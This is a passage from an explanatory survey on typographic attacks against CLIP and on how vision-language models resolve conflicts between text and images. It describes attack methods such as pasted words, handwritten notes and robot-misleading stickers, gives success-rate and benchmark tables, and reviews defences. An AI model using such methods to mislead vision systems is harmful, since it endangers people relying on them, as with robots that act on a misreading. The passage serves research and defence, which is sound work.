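The sum runs over all the labels j, and s is a fixed number that magnifies the differences in similarity. Suppose s is 100, and a photo of an apple with a note on it has a similarity of 0.26 with "apple" and 0.31 with "iPod". The gap of 0.05 becomes 5, so "iPod" gets e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of "apple". If these are the only labels, the probability of "iPod" is 99.3%. A small difference in similarity can therefore produce a very confident answer, and that confidence only means that one label matched the photo better than the others on the list.

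The words on the note are part of the picture, so the image encoder processes them as pixels, together with the apple. The text encoder receives only the labels. "Read first, look later", a slogan for CLIP's behaviour, describes how much weight the writing gets, not the order of steps.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, attached handwritten labels to everyday objects and had CLIP classify the photographs. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple with a note saying "iPod" on it as an iPod, with near certainty. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read and proposed this kind of attack.

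To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers pasted a word at the same eight places on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. An attack succeeded if CLIP ranked the target class first, and they excluded photographs that CLIP had already put in that class. In one example, CLIP ranked "Chihuahua" first for a picture of a chihuahua, at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the picture, "pizza" got 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

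| Writing | Target class | Pixels changed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4 | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0 | 36.4 |

The best attack succeeded 97% of the time. But Goh and colleagues picked these words because they worked. They found some by looking for parts of the network that were sensitive to particular words, and others by trying short ImageNet class names one after another. A random word would probably succeed less often.

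The researchers measured the success rates in the table using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's output, in place of the text encoder. The writing still changed the answer, so its effect must arise in the image encoder.

People have a milder form of the same problem. In the Stroop effect, they are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells out a different colour. When Goh and colleagues gave CLIP such words to classify by colour, it had a very high error rate. They point out that CLIP, unlike a person, can't slow down for a harder item.

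### One unit for a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues also examined the image encoder's individual units, or neurons, to see which pictures activated each one most. Many responded to both a thing and its written name. One responded to spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to the word "spider". The idea for the "trash" attack came from a neuron that responded to waste containers and to images of the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", which is how dollar signs could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

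CLIP's training favours such units. A photo of a shop sign reading "bakery" probably has a caption about a bakery, so recognising the written word helps match the two. Relying on written words works on much of the web but fails when someone writes the wrong word. CLIP's ability to link words to meanings also seems to depend on the alphabet. Goh and colleagues found neurons that responded to words for "thanks" in English, French, German and Spanish, but no case where CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

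The encoder can produce different vectors for a spider and for the word "spider" even if one neuron responds to both. Thousands of other neurons contribute to the vector, and some respond to lettering itself. The encoder's output could therefore contain enough information to tell the two apart, even if the comparison with a list of labels doesn't use that information.

### Pictures where the writing loses

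The slogan "read first, look later" seems to come from Noever and Miller Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, although they write that previous authors had shown the same tendency. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, attribute nearly the same words to Goh and colleagues, but the phrase isn't in Goh and colleagues' section on typographic attacks or in OpenAI's account of the work.

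Noever and Miller Noever tested CLIP on many kinds of misleading writing, using ImageNet's classes as the labels. CLIP classified an apple with the word "bee" on it as a bee, with a confidence above 98%. The word "beetle" also misled CLIP, even though it wasn't one of the labels, because CLIP chose the nearest label.

Their examples are most useful where the attack fails:

- A small "bike" on a photo of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence but didn't change its answer. Larger writing did, though it also used different words ("mountain bike" and "oxcart").
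- Changing "Granny" to "Grannie" in a written label made CLIP go by the picture again. Some other misspelled labels still worked.
- Red letters failed on a picture where black ones succeeded.
- On street signs, CLIP recognised the object and not the text.
- An empty crossword with "meat loaf" written over it became a meat loaf, but when other words filled the background, the letters had to be much larger.

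In another picture, the researchers wrote "alphabet" in letters made of spider webs, and CLIP classified it as "spider web". These are all single demonstrations. They show that writing doesn't always determine the label, but not how often it does, and a different photograph or font might have reversed some of the results. For instance, the red letters may have failed because of their contrast with the background rather than their colour.

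Putting a note on the apple changes only the output of CLIP's image encoder. The text encoder, which is the text transformer, receives the same labels with or without the note, so its output stays the same. The paper's conclusion that the text transformer "dominates" the network that processes the image therefore can't be right. The linear probes confirm this, since the attack worked without any text encoder.

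Pixel changes that are hard to see can also outweigh writing in an image. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort put stickers on pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A sticker with the wrong word changed CLIP's answer, and such a pixel change then moved the picture into a third class. According to the summary in Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a new sticker could then restore the original class, another pixel change could undo that, and so on, with the latest attack always determining the result. Writing strongly influences the vector, but a stronger influence can cancel it, so CLIP evidently has no fixed rule of following text.

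### What the list of labels leaves out

ImageNet's classes include "Granny Smith" and "iPod", but none for an apple with a note that reads "iPod". Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in the same newsletter that CLIP might represent both the fruit and the note correctly and still choose "iPod", because it has to complete a caption with one of the classes. He therefore cautioned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod.

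The earlier calculation shows how much the choice of labels can affect the probabilities. If we add a third label, "an apple with a note saying iPod", and assume its similarity with the photo is 0.34, the new label gets 95% of the probability and "iPod" drops from 99% to under 5%, even though the picture and its vector are the same.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, answered Shah with links to demonstrations of this kind. Shah summarised them as showing that better-worded labels significantly reduce the error and that CLIP does "know" about the apple and the paper. The exchange contains no error rates, and the conclusion goes a little too far. A label that mentions both the apple and the iPod partly matches both the fruit and the writing, so it might score highest even if CLIP could not distinguish the object from the written word. A better test would also offer the label "an iPod with a note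 saying apple". To reliably score the true description higher, CLIP would have to represent more than the presence of two concepts.

Changing only the labels helps, but many of the errors remain. Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method, leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a learned token before every class name to make the comparison between image and label less sensitive to writing in the image. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested it on five CLIP models with RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words. Average accuracy rose from 55% to 64%.

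### Handwritten notes in 1,162 photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people photographed objects at home, in shops and on the street. Each object had a sticky note beside it with an unrelated English word or phrase on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

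Every photograph also has two altered versions. In one, the researchers painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving the note blank. In the other, they put the word back in a printed font. Any difference in results between the blank and handwritten versions must come from the writing, because the object, background and note are the same.

Westerhoff and colleagues first tested 99 CLIP-type models. Each model chose between two labels, the object and the attack word. On average, handwritten attack words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and printed ones by 36. Iranmanesh and Liu at one point cite the first figure as 26% instead of 26 percentage points. Since chance is 50%, a model that falls from 98% to 72% keeps only 46% of its above-chance accuracy. The last column below gives this percentage for handwriting, calculated from the reported scores.

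| Model | Blank note (%) | Handwriting (%) | Print (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50 | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 | −28 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 | −33 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B-16 | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 | 39 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 64 |

Negative retention means that the model followed the note more often than the object. OpenAI's own CLIP models did this. The early demonstrations used those models, so they exaggerate how vulnerable the whole family is. SigLIP, a later design with a different training objective, did much better. It also beat CLIP, 76% to 69%, when both were trained on the same data.

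These results also bear on Branwen's reply. Westerhoff and colleagues built each label's vector from sentence templates that CLIP's developers had recommended for better accuracy, and OpenAI's models still lost around 60 points. Ordinary care with the wording therefore doesn't solve the problem, though a label that describes the note may.

Training data made a large difference. Ten models with the same architecture and training method, but different data, scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes. One of the weaker models (71%) was trained on pictures that OpenAI's CLIP had selected for similarity to their captions. Westerhoff and colleagues think this filter passes on CLIP's susceptibility to written labels. A plausible reason is that CLIP gives a high score to a picture with its caption's words written in it, so the filter would keep many such pictures.

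Some models may be more robust only because they are worse at reading. Of two models trained on data from the DataComp project, the one with the smaller training set scored 80% and the one with the larger set 68%. These networks cut a picture into square patches, and a model with patches 32 pixels wide scored 75%, compared with 69% for a similar one with 16-pixel patches, perhaps because smaller patches preserve the shapes of letters better. The number of parameters had no visible effect. Larger notes misled the models more than smaller ones, which agrees with Noever and Miller Noever's single example of small type.

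### When a language model sits behind the encoder

Vision-language models pass the image encoder's output to a large language model, which writes the answer. Westerhoff and colleagues asked twelve of these models which entity was in the picture, and gave them the object and the attack word as options (a) and (b), in random order.

| Model | Blank note (%) | Handwriting (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
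| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 18 |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 16 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 95 |

The LLaVA rows are the most informative because all three models use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336. With CLIP's usual comparison of vectors, that encoder chose the right label for only 34% of the photographs. Combined with a 34-billion-parameter language model, it reached 85%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained the information about the object, at least for most of the pictures on which CLIP failed. This supports Shah's point better than the demonstrations with longer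 labels do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a vision-language model receives a separate vector for every image patch, while CLIP compares labels with a single summary vector.

Larger language models generally did better, but not always. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, did worse than the largest LLaVA, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one. A better image encoder doesn't necessarily help either. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that had ranked as safer in their own test. Robustness didn't clearly improve, and overall performance fell.

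They conclude that print is a good substitute for handwriting in research. This holds well for the CLIP-type models. Among those that did well on the blank notes, handwriting misled the average model on 359 photographs, and print misled it on 341 of those. For the vision-language models, print gives a fair estimate of how often they fail but is a poor guide to which photographs they fail on. The totals are similar (325 for handwriting and 297 for print), but only 201 photographs are in both groups.

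The newest model in this test, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and there appear to be no SCAM results for models from 2026. GPT-4o lost under three points, which suggests that current frontier models would do well on a plain sticky note. This attack is fairly mild because nobody optimised the word, its position or the writing for the model, and the question offered only two answers.

### A robot that picks up the wrong object

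A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu tested this in a simulated home, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put stickers naming the requested object, such as "cup", elsewhere in the scene. If a sticker and another object appeared together in the robot's camera view, CLIP could label that object a cup.

The robot then stored the label in its three-dimensional map of the home, where it stayed after the sticker was out of view. The robot planned its route from this map, so it could go to, grasp and deliver the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu report that the attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%).

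The researchers used only 59 of the 1,199 episodes in the full test set. They left out the rest because the robot seldom completes the task even without stickers, and they wanted only cases where they could attribute a failure to the attack. That makes sense for studying the mechanism, but it means that 67.8% isn't an estimate of how often a sticker would mislead a household robot. The small sample also leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

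Iranmanesh and Liu also had to modify the robot to make it vulnerable. Originally, a program other than CLIP named the objects, and they expected stickers to have no effect on it. They added a step that lets CLIP overrule that program whenever CLIP's similarity score passes a threshold. They argue that this resembles robots built around CLIP, and they separately confirmed the weakness in one such system, which can navigate but not pick things up. Their experiment adds to the evidence from photographs by showing that a single misreading can persist and lead to a physical action, but it doesn't establish that robots in use have this weakness.

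### Finding and editing the parts that read

The most recent explanation of CLIP's sensitivity to writing concerns its attention heads. Each layer of a vision transformer, the usual type of image encoder, has several heads that move information between patches of the image. An extra slot, the class token, gathers information from the patches and becomes the vector that represents the image. Liu and colleagues looked for heads that mainly carry written content to the class token.

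For a given head, let Aⱼ be the share of attention that the class token gives to patch j, and Vⱼ the strength of some concept in that patch. The amount of the concept that reaches the class token is F = Σ AⱼVⱼ. If the attention score for patch j rises slightly, F changes at a rate of

Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F)

For example, a picture might have three patches, containing writing, an apple and background, with attention shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and concept strengths of 2, 1.5 and 0. Then F is 1.45, and the rates are 0.275 for the writing, 0.015 for the apple and −0.29 for the background. Liu and colleagues set negative rates to zero, average the rates separately for patches with and without writing, and divide the average for writing by the sum of the two averages. Here the result is 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.0075), or 97%, so the head is mostly passing on what the writing contributes.

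The researchers tried many random directions in each attention head's output and averaged the scores, so they didn't need to know in advance which concepts a head handles. They used 1,280 ImageNet photographs with words pasted on, so they knew which patches contained text. For every head that scored well above the others in its layer, they made the class token attend only to itself, which stops the head from passing on anything from the patches.

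The table compares this method with Defense-Prefix and with Dyslexify, an earlier method that also edits attention heads but finds them by a stepwise search. Each figure is the average accuracy of five CLIP models, in per cent. The first three test sets are photographs with real misleading words. Liu and colleagues made the last set by using an image-editing model to add words to ImageNet pictures.

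| Test set | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 images) | 55.1 | 63.6 | 67.0 | 71.7 |
| Disentangling (180 images) | 51.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 78.7 |
| PAINT (110 images) | 54.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| IN-100-Text | 57.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 77.0 |

The new method improved individual models by 7.7 to 36.1 points. The largest gains were on Disentangling, a 2022 set by Materzyńska and colleagues with only 20 objects and 8 attack words. On RTA-100, which is far more varied, the gains were between 12 and 23 points. The new method's lead over Dyslexify also depends on the test conditions, because Liu and colleagues limited both methods to the same small sample of pictures. Dyslexify's own published results, which used more data, are higher on average, and for one of the five models they are better than the new method's results on both RTA-100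 and PAINT.

These experiments give stronger evidence about the mechanism than the neurons Goh and colleagues described, because switching off a head and seeing the error disappear shows that the head helped to cause it. A neuron's response to the word "trash" shows only that the encoder detects the word. Surprisingly few heads were involved. In one model, editing four heads raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53% to 67%, and editing fifteen raised it to 76%. Some errors remained even then, so other parts of the network must also carry some of the written content.

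The method did very little for vision-language models. Liu and colleagues applied it to the image encoders of seven models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, and asked them questions about pictures with misleading text. Average accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points, and for one InternVL model by 0.01. Gemma 3 12B still answered only half of the questions correctly, though the paper's abstract calls such gains substantial. One likely reason for the small gains is that these models use all the patch vectors, so information about the writing can reach the language model without the class token. The researchers also had to use the first patch in place of the class token, and it may be a poor substitute.

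### What a defence against reading costs

The edits lowered the CLIP models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by less than one percentage point. But classifying animals and household objects hardly ever requires reading, so this test barely measures how the edits affect tasks that do. Writing in a picture is often correct and useful. When Fort gave every CIFAR-10 picture a sticker with its true class, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 100%. The heads that carry a misleading "iPod" presumably also carry the word on a medicine bottle or a shop front, so switching them off would remove both.

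A defence for a model that has to read therefore needs to ignore the note when the question is about the apple and use it when the question is what the note says. An edit that is always active can't do this, because it takes effect before the image encoder has any information about the question. A vision-language model combines the question and the picture in its language model, which may partly explain why a larger language model helped LLaVA so much with no change to the encoder.

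## When a text and a picture disagree

A misleading note in a photograph reaches a vision-language model through its image encoder. Many applications also give the model separate text, such as a caption, a retrieved document or a web page. If that text contradicts the picture, the two support different answers.

### Blind faith in text

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten vision-language models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, maths problems with pictures, and web pages. They asked each question with three kinds of added text: matching, misleading and irrelevant. For example, one question was which green vegetable is on a pizza, and the picture shows green pepper. The matching text mentions green pepper, the misleading text mentions broccoli, and the irrelevant text is an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The picture always showed the correct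 answer, and the prompt warned the models that the text might be wrong.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the picture alone and then with misleading text added. All the models date from 2024.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 56.3 → 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 58.9 → 41.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 → 51.6 | 69.4 → 38.2 | 52.3 → 23.9 |
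| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 55.4 → 28.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 53.6 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 19.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 → 42.9 | 64.0 → 15.1 | 34.0 → 21.7 |

Without added text, Qwen2-VL-7B scored highest of the ten models on both photographs and documents, but each score fell by more than 30 points when misleading text was added. Claude Sonnet's scores fell very little except on maths.

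The web pages came from phishing sites, which imitate well-known companies to steal passwords. A detector can identify the brand on such a page and check whether the address belongs to that company. When Deng and colleagues inserted the name of an invented brand into the page's text, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, although the screenshot still showed the real brand. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy.

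To measure which source a model follows, the researchers also asked each question with only the text and with only the picture. They kept the questions where those two answers differed, then calculated a text preference ratio:

TPR = text answers / (text answers + picture answers)

With misleading text beside the photographs, this ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, 27% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude Sonnet. The researchers call the pattern "blind faith in text", which describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet.

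The term "blind" rests partly on the finding that some models followed misleading text about as often as matching text. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the ratios were 85.5% and 86.3%. But the two ratios cover different questions, because they count only those where the model's text-only and picture-only answers differ. Misleading text makes these answers differ on most questions, while with matching text they differ mainly where the model has misread one of the sources, often the picture. A model that relied on text whenever it was unsure of the picture would therefore have a higher ratio for matching text, even if it couldn't detect a false statement. So a gap between the ratios is weak evidence of good judgement, and the near absence of one in LLaVA-NeXT-7B is worse than it looks.

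### Size, order and instructions

Larger language models reduced the problem somewhat. On photographs with misleading text, the preference ratio fell from 86% for LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters to 74% with 13 billion and 68% with 34 billion. Going from 13 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy by only five points, from 37.6% to 42.9%, compared with 27 points in the previous section's sticky-note tests of the same model, also called LLaVA 1.6. One plausible reason is that the misleading text is a full sentence answering the question, while the note contained only an unrelated word or phrase.

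Deng and colleagues tested the effect of input order on a single model, Phi3.5. When the text came before the image, the model followed the text more often, whether the text was matching, misleading or irrelevant. They suggest that Phi3.5 inherited a bias towards certain positions from its language model.

Telling a model which source to use had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average preference ratio was 16.8% with a prompt to focus on the text and 14.2% with a prompt to focus on the image. When misleading text accompanied the photographs, the image prompt raised the model's accuracy by four points, to 54.8%.

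### An explanation from the training data

Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they train on far more text than images. Their argument is a theorem about a model that trains on N text-only examples and M examples that include images. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it limits the model's expected error on each kind of data:

text-only error ≤ a₁ + c × M/(N + M) + g

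error with images ≤ a₂ + c × N/(N + M) + g

Here a₁ and a₂ are the lowest errors the model could reach on each kind of data, and g shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The term c is the largest difference between the two errors for any one setting of the model's parameters. If 99% of the examples are text-only, the limit on the error with images includes 99% of c, while the limit on the text-only error includes 1% of it.

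This supports the explanation only weakly. The formulas give upper limits, and two errors with different limits can still be equal. Even if a model makes more errors with images than with text, it won't necessarily follow the text when the two disagree. It could also give an answer that neither source supports. Deng and colleagues found that models often did this when they had high uncertainty about both sources.

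### Fine-tuning against text bias

The same researchers reduced the bias with only 1,000 training examples, divided into five equal groups. Three groups were questions about pictures with matching, misleading or irrelevant text. The other two were ordinary questions about pictures and text-only tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new questions about photographs.

| Model | Picture alone | Matching text | Misleading text |
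|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, original | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned | 77.5 | 87.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 84.2 | 87.0 | 82.7 |

Both models became far better at resisting misleading text, but they also made less use of correct text. Matching text raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by seven points before fine-tuning but by only three afterwards. The text-only tasks were included partly to limit this side effect. Without them, models tended to reject all text.

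Some of the gain carried over to other tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B's average accuracy over the three kinds of text rose from 80.8% to 89.0% on documents and from 53.9% to 57.2% on maths. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the gain on maths was less than one percentage point.

The picture is always right in this training set, so the rule "if the text and picture disagree, trust the picture" gives the correct answer every time. A model can learn that rule without learning to judge which source is more reliable, much as BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence when it trained on AddSent's output. A fairer test would include blurred or outdated pictures with captions that correct them. The fine-tuned models might do worse on such examples than they did before fine-tuning.

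### Models that favour the picture

Deng and colleagues asked only about the content of pictures. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, also asked about captions. They paired each picture with a false caption, such as a picture of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked the model either what was in the picture or what the caption said. The question determined which source the model should answer from.

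They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each. Two of them, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when reporting captions than when reporting pictures. A caption is short and requires no interpretation, yet these models often named what the picture showed instead. Their language parts could report the captions without a picture, so the picture must have interfered. These models are built on language models trained mostly on text, so the imbalance in Deng and colleagues' theorem can't fully explain why a model relies more on text or on pictures.

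The other two models leaned towards the text on some datasets. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's percentage accuracy when the picture and caption disagreed. Pascal VOC and ImageNet100 contain ordinary photographs, the two CIFAR sets contain very small pictures, and CUB-Color asks for the main colour of a bird.

| Question about | Pascal VOC | ImageNet100 | CUB-Color | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
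| the picture | 91.7 | 88.3 | 59.4 | 34.5 | 31.4 |
| the caption | 86.0 | 86.6 | 78.1 | 98.3 | 98.4 |

On Pascal VOC and ImageNet100, the model usually reported whichever source the question asked for. On the CIFAR sets, it failed on about two-thirds of the questions about pictures, possibly because the pictures' low resolution made them weaker evidence.

Hua and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. On Pascal VOC, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could recover the picture's label, the caption's label, and whether the two matched. The models had therefore encoded both sources, and their errors came later, in selecting between them. Across models and datasets, accuracy correlated strongly (0.94) with how the vectors in the last layer were grouped. For instance, when vectors for the same caption were closer together than vectors for the same picture,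 the model tended to report the caption.

As in the work on CLIP, some attention heads had a large influence on the result. The researchers multiplied the output of one head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten, which mostly helped the model report whichever source the question asked about. Its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 92.3% on captions in Pascal VOC and from 34.5% to 44.5% on pictures in CIFAR-10. Doing the same to another head made the model favour the picture regardless of the question, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10's pictures to 47.5% but cut it on Pascal VOC's captions to 55.0%. With either change, the model still got more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, so no single head explains the failure.

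### The same passage as text and as an image

A photograph and a caption differ in both content and form, so it is hard to tell which difference a model responds to. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed the difference in content by turning text passages into images of the same words. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They first asked each model a question five times without any passage and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They took that answer to be what the model had memorised. Then they gave the model a passage that contradicted it, either as text or as an image, and measured how often the model followed the passage in all three of its replies. If I is that rate for images and T the rate for text, the gap is

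G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

A positive G means that the model followed the image version more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a G of 42.9 on one dataset, which means it followed the image version 2.5 times as often as the text version. Rates of 50% and 20% would give this G, as would rates of 5% and 2%, so a large G can come from a small difference between the two rates.

Nine of the 13 models had a positive G on each of the two datasets, which indicates a preference for images, though mostly a weak one. On ConflictQA, whose false passages came from language models, all ten open models had a G between −10 and 10. The LLaVA models favoured text on both datasets.

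In a second experiment, the models received a text and an image that contradicted both each other and the memorised answer. The table gives G on ConflictQA for some of the models. The last two columns differ only in whether the text or the image came just before the question.

| Model | One source | Both, text last | Both, image last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 79.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 63.4 |
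| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 4.4 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.1 | −69.0 | 73.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.5 | −21.3 | 84.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | −5.3 | −81.6 | −85.7 |

Changing the order reversed the preference of eight models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap, a dataset of real passages with the answer replaced. Most of the reversals favoured the later source. In Deng and colleagues' test of Phi3.5, text had more influence when it came first, so the effect of order isn't the same for every model and task.

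Lee and colleagues describe the preference between two conflicting sources as "essentially arbitrary". That is fair for the models as a group, but some were consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured the image in every condition on both datasets, and the two LLaVA models always favoured the text. Every image was a picture of a text passage, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would favour a photograph over its caption.

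The models may differ partly because some can read the image more clearly than others. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL the image in the 336-pixel format that LLaVA uses, its G on NQ-Swap fell from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The smaller format probably made the words harder to read. The opposite change hardly affected LLaVA, so image preparation can't explain all the differences between the models.

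Attempts to fix the imbalance had mixed results. Prompting GPT-5.4 to consider both sources raised its G from 1.8 to 71.3 when the text came last, the opposite of the intended effect. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting examples reduced its preference for an image that came last from 73.8 to 52.0, but its preference for a text that came last barely changed (from −69.0 to −67.1). Deng and colleagues reported a much larger improvement, but their goal was easier because their models only had to learn to favour the picture.

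### Weighing two sources of evidence

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) offers a possible explanation for both kinds of preference. A model may follow the text because it gives text more weight, or because that particular text is stronger evidence than the picture. Earlier tests couldn't separate these two causes because they used one fixed version of each source.

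The researchers used 2,765 questions about documents and photographs, each with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. Many of the passages came from Deng and colleagues. The researchers made 36 versions of each question by combining six levels of blur in the picture, from none to 32 pixels, with six levels of noise in the passage, from 0% to 100% of its words replaced with random ones. The main experiment tested three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters and the somewhat larger GLM-4.6V-Flash. All four models' answers shifted towards the text as the picture got blurrier and towards the picture as the text got noisier.

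They measured a model's preference, s, as the logarithm of the probability of the text's answer divided by the probability of the picture's answer. A positive s favours the text, a negative s favours the picture, and zero means no preference. Their formula is

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

- π is the model's preference when it sees only the question.
- e_T is how far the preference moves from π when the model also sees the text, but no picture.
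- e_V is the same for the picture without the text. It is usually negative because the picture supports the other answer.
- β_T and β_V are the weights that the model gives to the text and the picture when it has both. They stay the same for all questions in a dataset.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. In logarithms, the new preference is the old one plus a term for how much better the evidence fits one answer than the other. If the text and the picture are independent once the answer is known, this term is the sum of one part for each source, which gives the formula with both weights equal to 1. The researchers let the weights vary because studies of how people combine sight and sound had needed a similar correction.

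Suppose, as an invented example, that e_T = 3, e_V = −2, β_T = 0.8, β_V = 1 and π = 0. Then s = 0.8 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 0.4, so the text's answer gets about 60% of the probability shared by the two answers. The model follows the text even though it gives the picture more weight. If blurring the picture changes e_V to −1, s rises to 1.4 and the text's share to 80%. If instead noise halves e_T to 1.5, s falls to −0.8 and the model follows the picture.

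Something similar happened with a real model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a set of everyday scenes. It gave the picture more weight than the text (0.71 against 0.48), but the text's evidence was stronger, averaging 4.77 against −1.65 for the picture. With an average π of −0.10, the formula gives an s of about 1.0, which favours the text.

### How well the formula predicts

To test the formula, Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from versions with at most one source damaged. They then predicted the model's preferences on new questions with both sources damaged. The table gives R², the share of the variation in s that each rule explains. "Stronger source" means following whichever source gives the clearer preference on its own, and "plain sum" means setting both weights to 1. The last column is the range of β_T/β_V over the three datasets, where a value below 1 means the picture has more weight.

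| Model | Stronger source | Plain sum | Weighted sum | β_T/β_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56–0.65 |

The weighted sum fit clearly better than both simpler rules, which suggests that the models combine the two sources instead of picking one. More complicated rules hardly improved the fit. Letting the effect of one source depend on the other raised R² by at most 0.001, and removing the restrictions on π raised it by at most 0.017.

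The weights also worked for other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out parts of the picture and rewrote the passage to support its answer less clearly, but kept the original weights. R² was within about 0.02 of what newly estimated weights achieved. Three of the models gave similar results in versions with 7 to 12 billion parameters, with R² between 0.76 and 0.87.

When neither input was damaged, the text was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the picture for every model and dataset in the main experiment. The researchers had expected this because the text states the answer, while the model has to work it out from the picture. On this account, much of what looks like blind faith in text occurs because the text is stronger evidence, not because the models give text more weight.

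The formula predicts a score, which doesn't always match the answer a model would give. When the researchers let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, the models' choices agreed with the sign of s in 75–82% of cases. That figure excludes the 20–25% of comparisons in which a model changed its choice when the order of the options changed. The formula also has no term for the order of the picture and the text, because the picture always came first. Order strongly affected Lee and colleagues' models, so the weights might be quite different with the text first.

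### When following the text is a mistake

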